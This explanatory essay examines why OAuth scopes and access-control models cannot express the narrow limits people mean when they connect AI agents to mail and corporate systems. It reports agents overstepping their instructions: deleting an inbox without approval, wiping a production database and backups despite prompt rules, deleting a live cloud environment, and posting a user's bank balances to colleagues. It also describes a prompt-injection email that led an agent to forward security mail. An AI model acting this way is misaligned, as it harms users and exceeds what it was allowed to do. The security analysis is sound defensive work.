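# Why narrow permissions for AI agents in corporate email and networks are hard to express

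## What a permission says and what an instruction means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools on a user's behalf. Companies connect agents to mail, calendars, shared files and internal accounts to sort messages, draft replies and look up information. Agents need permission to do this, but the available permissions were designed for ordinary software. Each permission covers an operation, such as reading mail or sending mail. A person who asks an agent to deal with the morning's urgent messages means something much narrower. Expressing that request in a form a machine can check is a problem in access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data.

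In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) divide an agent into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a language model, reads the user's request and proposes an action. The executor runs the action and returns the result, which the planner uses to propose the next one. This repeats until the planner declares the task complete. Each request to a service is a tool call, made of an operation and its arguments. In their prototype, one such call is `send_email alice bob 'Hello' 'An Email'`, where `send_email` is the operation and the sender, recipient, subject and text are the arguments.

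Many services offer tools to agents through a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The version of MCP released that month puts the tool's name in a header of each call, so a gateway can authorise the call from the name without parsing the arguments (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

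### How an agent gets into a mailbox

Agents usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on an account at another service without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that people previously gave outside programs their passwords. Each program then had everything the password gave access to, and users could not limit it to part of the account or to a period of time. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a particular scope, a lifetime and other conditions of access. A scope is a named permission, defined in advance by the service, that authorises a set of operations.

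Suppose an employee, Alice, wants an agent to work in her mailbox. The agent's software sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server with a list of the scopes it requests. Alice signs in there, so the agent never receives her password. A consent screen then shows her the requested access. In an example from Microsoft, the program requests permission to see her profile and read the contents of her mailbox. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for a token. From then on, the agent presents the token with every call, and Alice need not see any of these calls. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then carries it out.

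Under Hardt's standard, the authorization server defines the scope strings. The program requests some of them, and the server may grant fewer than it requested. Alice can refuse, but she cannot write her own scope. Google tells developers to choose "the most narrowly focused scope possible", which is sound advice, but they can choose only from the scopes on its list. The full description of one Gmail scope is "Send email on your behalf."

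An agent can also act without Alice. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, under which a program acts for a signed-in user, from application permissions, under which it acts under its own identity. A permission with the same name grants different access in each case. With the delegated form of a permission to read all files, a program working for an employee, Tom, can read the files Tom can already open. With the application form, it can read any file in the organisation. Only an administrator can consent to the application form, and Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* warns that the program then has "fully unconstrained access" to whatever the permission governs. A program with the application permission to send mail can send it as any user, although administrators can use the company's mail server to confine the program to particular mailboxes.

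Microsoft advises against application access wherever a user would normally sign in, but its list of proper uses includes a daily script that checks emails from certain contacts and sends automated responses, which is close to what many people want from an agent. The limit to "certain contacts" is written into the script's code. A developer wrote it, a colleague could review it, and it stays the same from day to day. The broad permission is tolerable because the program using it does only a narrow task. An agent has no such fixed code. Its model determines each step as it runs, so a limit that a script would have in its code has to be set somewhere else.

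### The set of actions behind a name

Security engineers describe access control as a relation between a subject, an operation and an object. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, defines the subject as the person or program that makes a request, the object as the thing being protected, and the operation as what the subject wants to do to it, such as read, edit or delete. A policy is the rule that determines whether to allow a request. In the simplest case it is a list of permitted triples. If the list contains (agent, Alice's inbox, read) but no triple that pairs the agent with deletion, the agent may read the inbox but may not delete anything.

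The semantics of a permission is the set of actions it stands for. Its name and the sentence on the consent screen are labels for that set, and may describe it well or badly. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, writes M(*s*) for the set of operations that a scope *s* authorises according to the service's own tables. An agent usually holds several scopes, which together make up its grant, *F*. The authority footprint of the grant, A(*F*), is the union of the sets M(*s*) for every scope *s* in *F*. It contains everything the holder can do, whether or not the task calls for it. If the task *T* is also a set of operations, the grant is sufficient when *T* ⊆ A(*F*), meaning that the footprint contains every operation the task needs.

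It is easy to check whether the footprint is sufficient, but harder to check whether it contains too much, because that depends on what the user meant. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave their prototype the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent." Most office workers would know what to do with it, and would also observe limits that the sentence mentions in passing or leaves out.

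| Limit | What a check would have to look at | Can an operation name state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | The operation | Yes, where deletion is a separate operation |
| Open only unread messages about work | The message's status and its subject matter | No |
| Answer only the urgent ones | The message's content, and a judgement about it | No |
| Write only to the people who are waiting for an answer | The recipient, and the message under reply | No |
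| Send one reply to each | The calls the agent has already made | No |
| Let nothing confidential leave the company | The recipient, and where the text of the reply came from | No |

An operation name can't express any of these limits, but the reason differs for each. The recipient is an argument of the call, so a permission with a field for recipients could restrict it. Limiting the number of replies requires a record of earlier calls, because the tenth copy of a message looks just like the first. The message has no reliable field for urgency, since any sender can type "urgent" into the subject line.

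The last limit concerns where information goes after the agent has read it, which permission to read does not control. Saltzer and Schroeder drew this distinction in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program work with data while making sure that it cannot release them.

Alice may also not have decided what she wants. An urgent question from a client is surely "related to work", and any answer to it goes outside the company. She might be happy for the agent to confirm a meeting but not to quote a price, or she may not have thought about it. The intended boundary, *B*, is the set of actions she would accept as part of the task, whether or not she has stated it. Anyone writing *B* down would therefore have to ask her about part of it or guess.

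Excess authority is the footprint minus the intended boundary, A(*F*) \ *B*, and both sets must be in the same units. Suppose an agent has two operations, reading mail and sending mail, and the task needs both. Measured in operations, there is no excess. Measured in the individual calls those operations permit, there is a lot. Reading covers every message in the archive, including the ones from Alice's doctor, and sending covers any text to any address, any number of times. Alice might accept only a dozen of these calls. Nearly all of the excess lies inside operations the task needs, so removing unneeded scopes doesn't remove it.

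### How excess authority does harm

An agent with far too much authority would do no damage if it always did what Alice meant. The risk comes from actions she didn't intend. The agent may make a mistake, such as sending a reply meant for one Bob to another. It may misread the instruction. "Respond" could mean acknowledging a message or doing what it asks, and if the message asks for approval of an invoice, under the second reading the agent would approve it. Or the agent may follow someone else's instruction, as in prompt injection, where it reads text in an email, page or file as data but follows it as an instruction.

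Tsai and Bagdasarian planted such a text in a mailbox. It was a message from an employee asking the reader to forward all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to a company address. With no policy in force, their agent forwarded the emails even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail into categories. The same call would have been correct if the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A rule allowing mail only to colleagues would not have blocked the forwarding, because the address belonged to the company.

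The classic remedy for excess authority is least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage that an accident or error can do, and they compared it to the military rule of "need to know". Nobody has to predict which error will occur. The principle clearly rules out giving Alice's agent permission to delete. But applying it requires that someone can say what the job requires, and that the system can grant exactly those privileges.

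A program can use even a minimal permission for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL, and one user who had learned that name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the billing records were lost.

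Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. The operating system allowed it to write statistics, and whoever ran it allowed it to write that person's output. It was meant to use only the user's authority when it wrote debugging output, but it had "no way of expressing these intents". Least privilege would have helped a little, because a licence covering only STAT would have protected the billing file. But a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics, because the compiler needed to write there.

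The engineers tried adding a command that let the compiler specify which authority it was using. They soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities, and that authority over things other than files worked by different mechanisms. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file and the compiler writes to whatever the ticket designates, so a user without a ticket for BILL cannot make it the output file.

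Alice's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It carries her authority to send mail, and it reads text from anyone who has her address. When it sends a message, the mail service checks her token, which doesn't show who wanted the message sent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C makes the same comparison and argues that the agent's case is worse. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, predicts the next token, and has no built-in way to separate the two. Training and labelling can make an attack harder, but he doubts that they will ever rule it out. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to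 the agent's tools would allow.

David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would stop most of what an outsider's email could cause. Applied strictly, it would also stop Alice's task, because an agent that had just read a stranger's urgent message could no longer reply in her name.

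### What the existing models leave open

Computer science does have a language for narrow permissions. Hu and colleagues review half a century of access control models. An access control list records which identities may use an object. Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as manager or analyst, and assigns people to those roles. Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a logical rule to the properties of the subject, the object and the circumstances. In their example, a rule lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. They write that only the computational language and the richness of the available attributes limit what such a system can express. It could easily express a rule that the agent may send a message if the recipient is a colleague, the message being answered carries the attribute "urgent"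 and no reply has yet been sent.

The rule works only if someone supplies the attribute. In the hospital, staff or scanning tools label the records, and the employer keeps a list of who is a nurse in which department. For Alice's mail, something has to read each message and decide whether it is urgent. That would most likely be another language model, and the sender controls the text it reads.

Someone also has to write the rule, and Hu and colleagues assume that an administrator or the data's owner does so in advance. Their guide does not cover in detail how to translate natural-language policy into digital policy. Alice, however, sets her boundary when she types her request, and it may be different an hour later. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that rules written in advance will allow too much in some contexts and too little in others, because their writers cannot foresee every case. They also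 argue that asking the user to confirm each action leads to fatigue and careless approval.

Some part of the system also has to enforce the rule. The mail service checks every call, but only against the scopes it defines, and it doesn't receive Alice's request. The agent's own software has the request, but the model inside it may make mistakes or be misled. Turning Alice's sentence into a rule that a dependable checker can apply is therefore a bigger obstacle than the logic of access control. It requires settling who writes the rule, what information the rule is based on, and which part of the system refuses the call.

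## Three accidents in which nobody attacked the agent

Three accidents that became public in 2026 show that excess authority can do harm without an attacker. One agent deleted mail when its user had asked only for suggestions. Another posted a man's bank balances to his colleagues, and a third deleted a live computing environment at Amazon. All three used access that someone had given them. A narrower permission might have prevented the harm in each case, if the service offered one and somebody thought to choose it.

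### An instruction lost from a long session

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. In February 2026 she let OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, work in her mailbox. She told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting them, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it. *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of such cases from the accountancy body ICAEW, quotes Yue's post about telling the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

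Yue said the agent had lost her instruction when its software compacted the session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Before each step, the agent's software assembles that text from the user's instructions, the calls made so far and their results. In a mailbox, those results include the contents of many emails. When the total approaches the limit, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. The instruction to wait was in the older part, and the summary left it out, so the model went on cleaning up the inbox without it.

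The agent's access to the mail service allowed deletion both before and after the compaction. The service had never received the condition, so the only safeguard was one sentence in the model's input.

Read-only permission, which Gmail and Microsoft 365 both offer, would have saved the messages. It would have been enough for the first half of the task, suggesting what to delete. But once Yue had approved a list, she would have had to delete the messages herself or give the agent permission to delete anything in the mailbox. She had asked for a rule that the agent may delete a message only if she has approved that message. A permission fixed beforehand cannot express that rule, because her approval comes during the session. A small program outside the model could keep the approved list and refuse every other deletion. Compaction would not affect the list, because it would not be in the model's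 context.

Exempting important instructions from compaction, so that the model sees them at every step, would have dealt with the failure Yue described, but a model can also disregard a rule that it still has. ICAEW reports that Jeremy Crane, a company founder, was watching an agent in the programming tool Cursor when it deleted his company's data. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) add in *Options, Not Clicks* that the agent removed the production (live) database and all its backups in a single call. It did so despite rules against destructive operations in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's software supplies to the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of these rules and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted, but the reply shows that the rule was still available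 to the model when it replied.

As the agent quoted it, that rule prohibited destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent deleted the database through a call to a different service, so a checker that enforced the quoted sentence literally would have allowed it. Any human reader can see that a ban on destroying code was not meant as permission to destroy a database. Someone who moves a condition from the prompt into a policy therefore can't just copy it, but has to work out every operation that could cause the harm.

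Li and colleagues conclude from such incidents that instructions in ordinary language "do not constitute enforceable authorization", because a model can ignore or misread them and they can lose their effect over long sessions. Instructions are still the only way to tell an agent what the task is, and they presumably prevent many unwanted actions. But they affect how likely a mistake is, while a permission limits what a mistake can do. A trial run can easily hide this difference, because an agent that waits for approval every time in a small test mailbox may never have reached the point where its software compacts the session history.

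### Bank balances in a company channel

SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX formerly called xAI, makes Grok Bot, a service that gives each user several named agents, called bots. In late September 2026 the service began inviting users to link their bank, card and investment accounts, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) reported. Within days, a bot belonging to Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, posted his bank balances to his company's executives.

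*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) draws on Mac's own posts and screenshots. The bot had prepared a "monthly financial audit" and posted it under Mac's name in a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The audit itemised his spending down to the septic tank drains for a gym he was building in a barn. When he protested, the bot replied that it was at fault and would delete the message if it was still up.

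Yue had at least stated her limit. Few people would think to tell an assistant that their colleagues shouldn't see their bank balance, even though they intend that limit too. A system that relies on users to state such limits will miss most of them.

Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to the bots' shared cloud computer. According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, in a version that postdates the incident, all the bots on an account use one computer, with the same files, browser sign-ins and command-line credentials. Connections to outside services also belong to the account, so every bot can use every connected app. Each bot has its own screen, but the screens are "not separate security boundaries". A user who sets up one bot for money and another for work may well believe that the two jobs are kept apart, but the bots share one set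 of permissions despite their separate names and conversations.

The Slack connection posts as the person who set it up, in any channel where that person can post. xAI correctly reassures users that an app can do only what their account can already do and "cannot raise your access". That limit would not have helped Mac, because he was allowed to read his own balance and to post in the executives' channel. Leaking the balance to that channel required no access beyond his own.

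Restricting the bank connection to reading would not have helped either, because the bot had to read the balances to produce the audit, and the leak involved no other access to the bank. The useful limits were on Slack access. A finance bot with no Slack connection could not have posted anything there, and a connection restricted to chosen channels could have excluded the executives' channel.

The documentation describes neither option. For Gmail, it advises disconnecting the mailbox if a bot should not use it, which also cuts off every other bot. For real separation, xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* recommends giving a piece of work "its own Cursor user", meaning a second account on the platform that hosts the bots. Mac could have had the separation he needed, but only by opening that second account. The service also has rules that require a bot to ask before certain actions, but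 their effectiveness depends on how well people answer.

The service did have the right kind of firm limit on email sent from a bot's own address, which bots can be given. When a scheduled routine writes a message from that address, the message stays a draft until the user presses Send, and users can't turn this off. No such hold appears in the description of the Slack connection, although a message to colleagues can be just as hard to take back.

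### How harmless permissions combine

When a user connects an app, the consent screen describes only that app. A user could reasonably let a bot post to Slack on one screen and see bank accounts on another. The authority footprint also lists "read a balance" and "post a message" separately, with no entry for posting the balance. The harm occurs when the result of one call becomes an argument of the next.

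The number of such sequences grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent that can read from ten places and write to five has fifty routes for data, and an eleventh source adds five more. Some of those routes use permissions the user accepted long before. According to *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (Beliūnas, 2026), Grok Bot became available in August 2026, so anyone who connected Slack at the start did so before the Finance integration existed. Linking a bank in late September changed what the agent could do with its Slack permission, but no one had to review that permission.

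*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before any agent runs. Applying least privilege means checking one program's permissions at a time. Parisel also counts what an agent might bring about through other agents. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource, such as a file or a queue, that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messaging as influence in both directions, because an agent that hands over a task also reads the result.

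A(*U*) is the set of actions that agent *U*'s own permissions allow. *U*'s effective autonomy, E(*U*), combines A(*U*) with A(*V*) for every agent *V* that *U* can reach through a chain of links. This is a worst case because it assumes that whatever *U* writes could lead *V* to do anything *V* can do.

Parisel counts only meetings that span distant parts of the organisation, because counting every meeting would link nearly all of a company's agents. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, then departments. If the smallest unit containing two different resources lies *D* levels below the root, their basic distance is 2<sup>−(2*D*+1)</sup>. That gives 1/2 for resources in different divisions, 1/8 for those in the same division but different departments, and 1/32 for those in the same department. A factor between 1 and 2 then raises the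 distance for sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, sensitive records in finance and engineering, two departments of one division, are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22 apart. Audit evidence and a legal record in another division are 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 apart.

The company chooses a threshold above zero, and a meeting becomes a link when its score reaches that threshold. The company also limits how far apart the actions in one agent's effective autonomy may be. A system meets the standard of least autonomy if every agent stays within that limit, the company has explicitly allowed every link, and no linked agents combine powers that policy keeps separate. A system would fail the last condition if an agent could influence the agent that approves its access.

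To apply this test to Mac's bots, suppose his personal accounts and his company's systems form two branches that meet only at the root, and his bank records carry the factor of 1.75. The distance between bank and Slack is then 0.875, well over the budget of 0.5 in Parisel's example. Because connections belong to the whole account, the finance bot exceeds the budget by itself. Parisel's example includes an agent that also fails by itself, because it can write audit evidence and read legal records.

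Suppose the service had given each bot its own connections but kept the shared files. The finance bot reads the bank account and saves a report, and the work bot opens the report and posts it to Slack. Mac's colleagues would see the same thing, but Parisel's score for shared resources would not register it. That score measures the distance between what the first agent can *write* and what the second can *read*. If the bots have no other permissions, the report is all the finance bot can write and all the work bot can read, so the distance is zero and no link appears. The calculation leaves out the bank account, which the finance bot reads, and the Slack channel, which the work bot writes to.

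Parisel deliberately excludes the shared file, leaving it to ordinary access controls. For confidential data this seems a mistake, because what matters is where the data started and ended up. A cautious analyst could avoid this by registering the two bots as agents that communicate with each other. The score then covers every action of both bots and is again 0.875.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* tests the method only on an invented company. A more basic problem is that the method blocks some combinations that people want. An agent that reads Mac's private calendar and tells his colleagues when he is away spans the same two branches as the agent that published his balances. Raising the budget enough to permit the first would also permit the second. Distinguishing them requires an information-flow rule, which would allow the agent to send Mac's availability to Slack but not his balances.

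Someone also has to draw the tree. Mac's company could list its own systems, but it probably wouldn't list an executive's personal bank account, and the bank has no reason to know about the company's Slack. Only the agent service held both connections, so only it could check the combination.

### An agent with an engineer's access

Press reports in February 2026 said that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in its cloud business, and that Kiro deleted the environment to rebuild it, which interrupted a service for customers. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. Li and colleagues cite the incident as proof that an agent can delete a production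 environment when permission boundaries are not rigorous enough.

These accounts differ over blame, but they agree that the agent was able to delete the environment because it worked with the engineer's authority.

Companies often give experienced staff more access than their daily work needs, because they may need it in an emergency and the company trusts them not to misuse it. An engineer with permission to delete a production environment knows that customers depend on it, and would normally talk to someone before deleting it and rebuilding it from scratch. None of this is written into the permission, so an agent that takes over the engineer's access gets the permission without the habits that made it reasonable to grant. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't make the role as safe to give to an agent as to an engineer.

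An administrator could have given the agent a narrower permission, because access rules in Amazon's cloud can name individual operations and resources. A rule could have let the agent change the environment but not delete it, or delete only test environments. Yue's condition depended on what she had approved a moment earlier, and keeping Mac's audit private required knowing where a piece of text had come from. In this case, the rule needs only a label showing whether an environment is in production. Companies can maintain that label reliably, and attribute-based access control handles such rules well. But an administrator would have had to write the rule for the agent, and an agent that borrows an engineer's role has no entry of its own to attach the rule to.

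Mac's bot also inherited its user's access. It posted as him, so it could enter every channel open to him, and his colleagues had no sign that a program had written the message. Anthropic tells administrators who connect its Claude agent to a company's tools to use "a dedicated identity you control rather than your personal login". On Slack, a bot with its own identity could have posted only in channels somebody had added it to, and the audit would have appeared under the bot's name. An administrator can still give a separate identity far too much access, but can also restrict it without restricting the person.

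### Whether the users were at fault

404 Media reported that Yue called her own accident a "rookie mistake". Ancell's article about Mac includes the line "He should've read the fine print." Amazon blamed user error. On this view, the permission systems worked, because no agent exceeded its access, and the remedy is for people to choose their settings more carefully.

Much of this is right. Yue could have withheld permission to delete. Beliūnas had described the bots' shared computer on 1 September, a month before Mac's balances appeared in Slack, so the arrangement was not secret. Three accidents that made the news also do not show how often agents go wrong, because the many uneventful sessions go unreported.

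The argument is strongest for Kiro. Amazon built both the agent and the cloud it was working in, it employs people to manage access, and the rule it needed was simple. Amazon in effect replied that somebody should have written that rule, which is true. The argument is weakest for Mac. To prevent the leak, he would have had to know that connections belong to the account and not to the bot, foresee that a private audit might end up in a work channel, and maintain a second account to keep the two apart. The maker could have spared every customer that work by letting users assign a connection to one bot.

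Calling an accident a user error also doesn't settle whether the permissions were good enough, since least privilege is meant to limit the damage from errors. These users weren't careless beginners, either. Yue's job is to keep AI systems from acting against people's wishes, and she still relied on a sentence in a prompt.

Yue could not have gotten what she asked for by being more careful, either. The available permissions let her choose only between an agent that could not delete anything and one that could delete messages she had never approved.

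## What Gmail and Microsoft 365 permissions can and cannot express

Yue's options depended on the permissions her mail service had published. Gmail and Microsoft 365 divide mailbox access into different permissions, so each can enforce some limits that the other can't.

### Gmail's scopes

Google lists fourteen Gmail scopes, of which six matter most to an agent that reads and answers mail.

| Scope | What it allows | Google's class |
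|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, such as the sender and subject, but not the text | Restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and the account's settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Send messages | Sensitive |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send messages | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, compose and send, and move messages to the trash | Restricted |
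| Full access | All of these, and permanent deletion that bypasses the trash | Restricted |

An app that requests a restricted scope must pass a stricter review than one that requests a sensitive scope. It also needs a security assessment if it stores the data on servers or transmits it.

Gmail's `gmail.readonly` scope lets an agent read mail and do nothing else, but a particular product may still require full access just to read, since its developer chooses which scopes to request. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a post on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a developer wanted permission only to send mail. Google's consent screen also listed reading, modifying and full access, apparently because n8n's Gmail connector requested them. Any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that many mail programs rely on, also requires full access, according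 to Google's *Restricted Scopes*. An agent that uses one of them just to read mail therefore also has permission to delete it permanently.

A user might want the agent to draft replies and leave them for her to send. No Gmail scope allows drafting without also allowing sending. A program with `gmail.compose` can create a draft and then send it with one more call, `drafts.send`, which Google's *Create and send draft emails* describes. The agent will leave sending to the user only as long as its software never makes that call.

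An app can get permission to send Gmail messages without permission to create drafts, and Google treats sending as the less serious permission. In *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a support thread from the automation company Pipedream, a user asked for an action that creates a draft. The reply was that Pipedream's main Gmail app could send mail but not create drafts, because drafting needed a restricted scope that the company did not yet have. An agent built on that app could have emailed anyone but could not have left a draft for approval. Google presumably restricts drafting more tightly to protect privacy, since a program that manages drafts can see those the user has already written.

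### Microsoft Graph's mail permissions

Programs access Microsoft 365 mail through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Its permission names combine a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint, as in `Mail.Read.Shared`. The constraints are fixed and broad, so they cannot express a limit such as "only messages from colleagues". `Shared`, for example, extends access to mail that other people have shared with the user.

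The main mail permissions come in both a delegated and an application form.

| Permission | Delegated form | Application form |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.ReadBasic` | Read the user's mail, without text or attachments | The same, in all mailboxes |
| `Mail.Read` | Read the user's mail | Read mail in all mailboxes |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | Create, read, change and delete the user's mail, but not send it | The same, in all mailboxes |
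| `Mail.Send` | Send mail as the user | Send mail as any user |

Neither Gmail nor Microsoft 365 can limit an agent to reading Alice's mail and drafting replies. Microsoft separates drafting from sending, so an agent with `Mail.ReadWrite` and no permission to send can prepare replies but cannot send them. However, `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets the agent delete any message in her mailbox. No combination of Gmail scopes allows drafting without sending. Alice could combine `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.compose` to protect the mail she has received, but the agent could still send messages.

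`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets a program rewrite messages that people have already sent or received, which few people would guess from its name. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (2026) demonstrates this by replacing the subject and text of a message in the Sent Items folder. A program can also add a recipient to a sent message. This doesn't deliver the message to that person, but anyone who looks at it later will assume the person saw it. Microsoft's *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026) announced in March that `Mail.ReadWrite` would stop allowing such changes on 31 December 2026. After that date, a program will need a new permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, and an administrator's consent to change the subject, text or recipients of anything but a draft.

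Under Microsoft 365's default consent settings, Alice can let an agent send mail in her name without asking anyone, but she needs an administrator's approval before it can read even a subject line. Microsoft changed these defaults in the second half of 2025, and Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* expected the part covering mail to be in place by late November. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, users can no longer approve `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` or `Mail.ReadBasic` for an app, except for Apple Mail, Thunderbird and a few other mail programs. `Mail.Send` is not on the list of blocked permissions, nor is it among the contact and task permissions that Microsoft (2026) added from June.

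Both companies thus guard reading more closely than sending. This makes sense for an ordinary app that might harvest people's mail, because an app that can only send has no mail to leak. But an agent that already has permission to read can disclose a secret or make a promise to a client by sending a message.

### Limiting an application to certain mailboxes

An agent that works at night or for a whole team may need application permissions. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how an administrator can narrow them on Exchange Online, the mail server behind Microsoft 365. The administrator defines a set of mailboxes by their properties and gives the app a role, such as reading mail, within that set. In one of Microsoft's examples, an app can read the calendars of Canadian users only. The set could also be Alice's mailbox alone.

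This control is easy to get wrong because permissions assigned in Exchange add to those the app already has in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and apps. If the app can already read all mailboxes through Entra and an administrator gives it a new permission to read only Alice's, it can still read everyone's mail until the administrator removes the Entra permission. Microsoft's command for testing which mailboxes an app can reach ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it can report that an app has no access to a mailbox the app is reading. Application access policies, the older mechanism that the Exchange roles replace, did narrow the Entra permissions.

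Changes to an app's permissions also take between 30 minutes and two hours to take effect, which is a long time if an agent is deleting mail. Even a correctly configured limit can only restrict an app to certain mailboxes, not to certain messages within them.

### The urgent messages as a grant

On Gmail, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` together form a narrow grant that covers Alice's request about her urgent work email. On Microsoft 365, a narrow grant for the same request combines `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send`, either in their delegated forms or in their application forms confined to her mailbox. An agent with either grant cannot delete anything.

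Neither grant can restrict the agent to particular senders, labels, dates or threads, so it can read the whole archive. Choosing `gmail.metadata` or `Mail.ReadBasic` instead would hide the text of messages, but the agent would have to judge urgency from the subject line and answer messages it had not read.

The permissions also don't limit who an agent can write to or how many messages it can send. Google does cap the use of its interfaces, and it adjusted the Gmail quotas from May 2026 partly to guard against "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning bulk transfers of data out of an account. But these quotas are meant for developers in general, not based on how many replies Alice wants, and they wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a contract in a single message.

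The permissions cannot express the purpose of an action. The same two permissions cover answering a client, forwarding the client's message to a competitor and writing to the whole staff. Google's review of an app can consider what the app is for, but the review takes place before the app takes any of these actions.

Gmail permissions can express one limit on when a program may act. Some scopes, meant for add-ons that run inside Gmail, let a program read messages, or manage drafts and send email, only when the user interacts with it. Google puts these scopes in its least sensitive class. They would suit an assistant that Alice opens while she reads a message, but not one that clears her inbox while she is in a meeting.

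An agent with read-only access cannot mark a message as read, because that changes the mailbox. A message it has answered therefore stays unread, and when the agent runs again an hour later, it may answer the same message twice. To avoid this, its software would have to keep a separate record of replies. With `gmail.modify` or `Mail.ReadWrite`, the agent could mark messages as read, but it could also put Alice's mail in the trash or delete it.

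### What real apps request

Ordinary office apps have the same problem. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that use Google accounts and judged that 50 (81%) requested more access than they needed. One was an Uber travel feature that looks for flight confirmations to offer a ride on arrival, but requests permission to read all the user's mail and settings.

The researchers chose popular and obscure apps from every category of Google's marketplace for workplace apps, and stopped once ten in a row added no new type of data or interface. They installed each app, recorded the access it requested, and inferred the access it needed from the description of what it does. Two of them labelled the apps independently and then discussed their disagreements.

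A need inferred from an app's description can be wrong, because the description may leave out a function. Li, Tian and Jin looked more closely at 11 randomly chosen apps from their set. Where the code was public, they compared the access each app requested with the calls it makes. Canvas, a learning platform, requested full control of the user's files in Google Drive but only read them. For apps with closed code, they could observe only what reached the user's device, which is weaker evidence.

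The 81% figure also combines two causes. Some developers request more access than they need, while others, like Uber's, request the only Gmail permission that fits the job and get access to the entire archive with it. Li, Tian and Jin do not separate these cases, so their figure doesn't show how much developers could improve matters using existing scopes.

The proposed remedy, OAuthHub, is a program on the user's computer or phone. It holds the broad Gmail token, fetches the mail, filters it and passes on only the result. For Uber, it would select messages that match a pattern for flights, extract the date and send Uber only that. It can also check actions, for example by blocking the note-taking app Notability from writing outside its own folder in Google Drive. Users can limit how often an app gets access and for how long.

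The researchers tested the idea in an online survey of 100 people in the United States. Each participant saw requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability, each in either its usual form or OAuthHub's narrower form. When Zoom requested its usual access to the calendar, 42.5% said they would be unlikely to agree, compared with 12% for the narrower request. That share fell by 56% for Uber and by 78% for Notability. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that people may act differently when they want to use a service.

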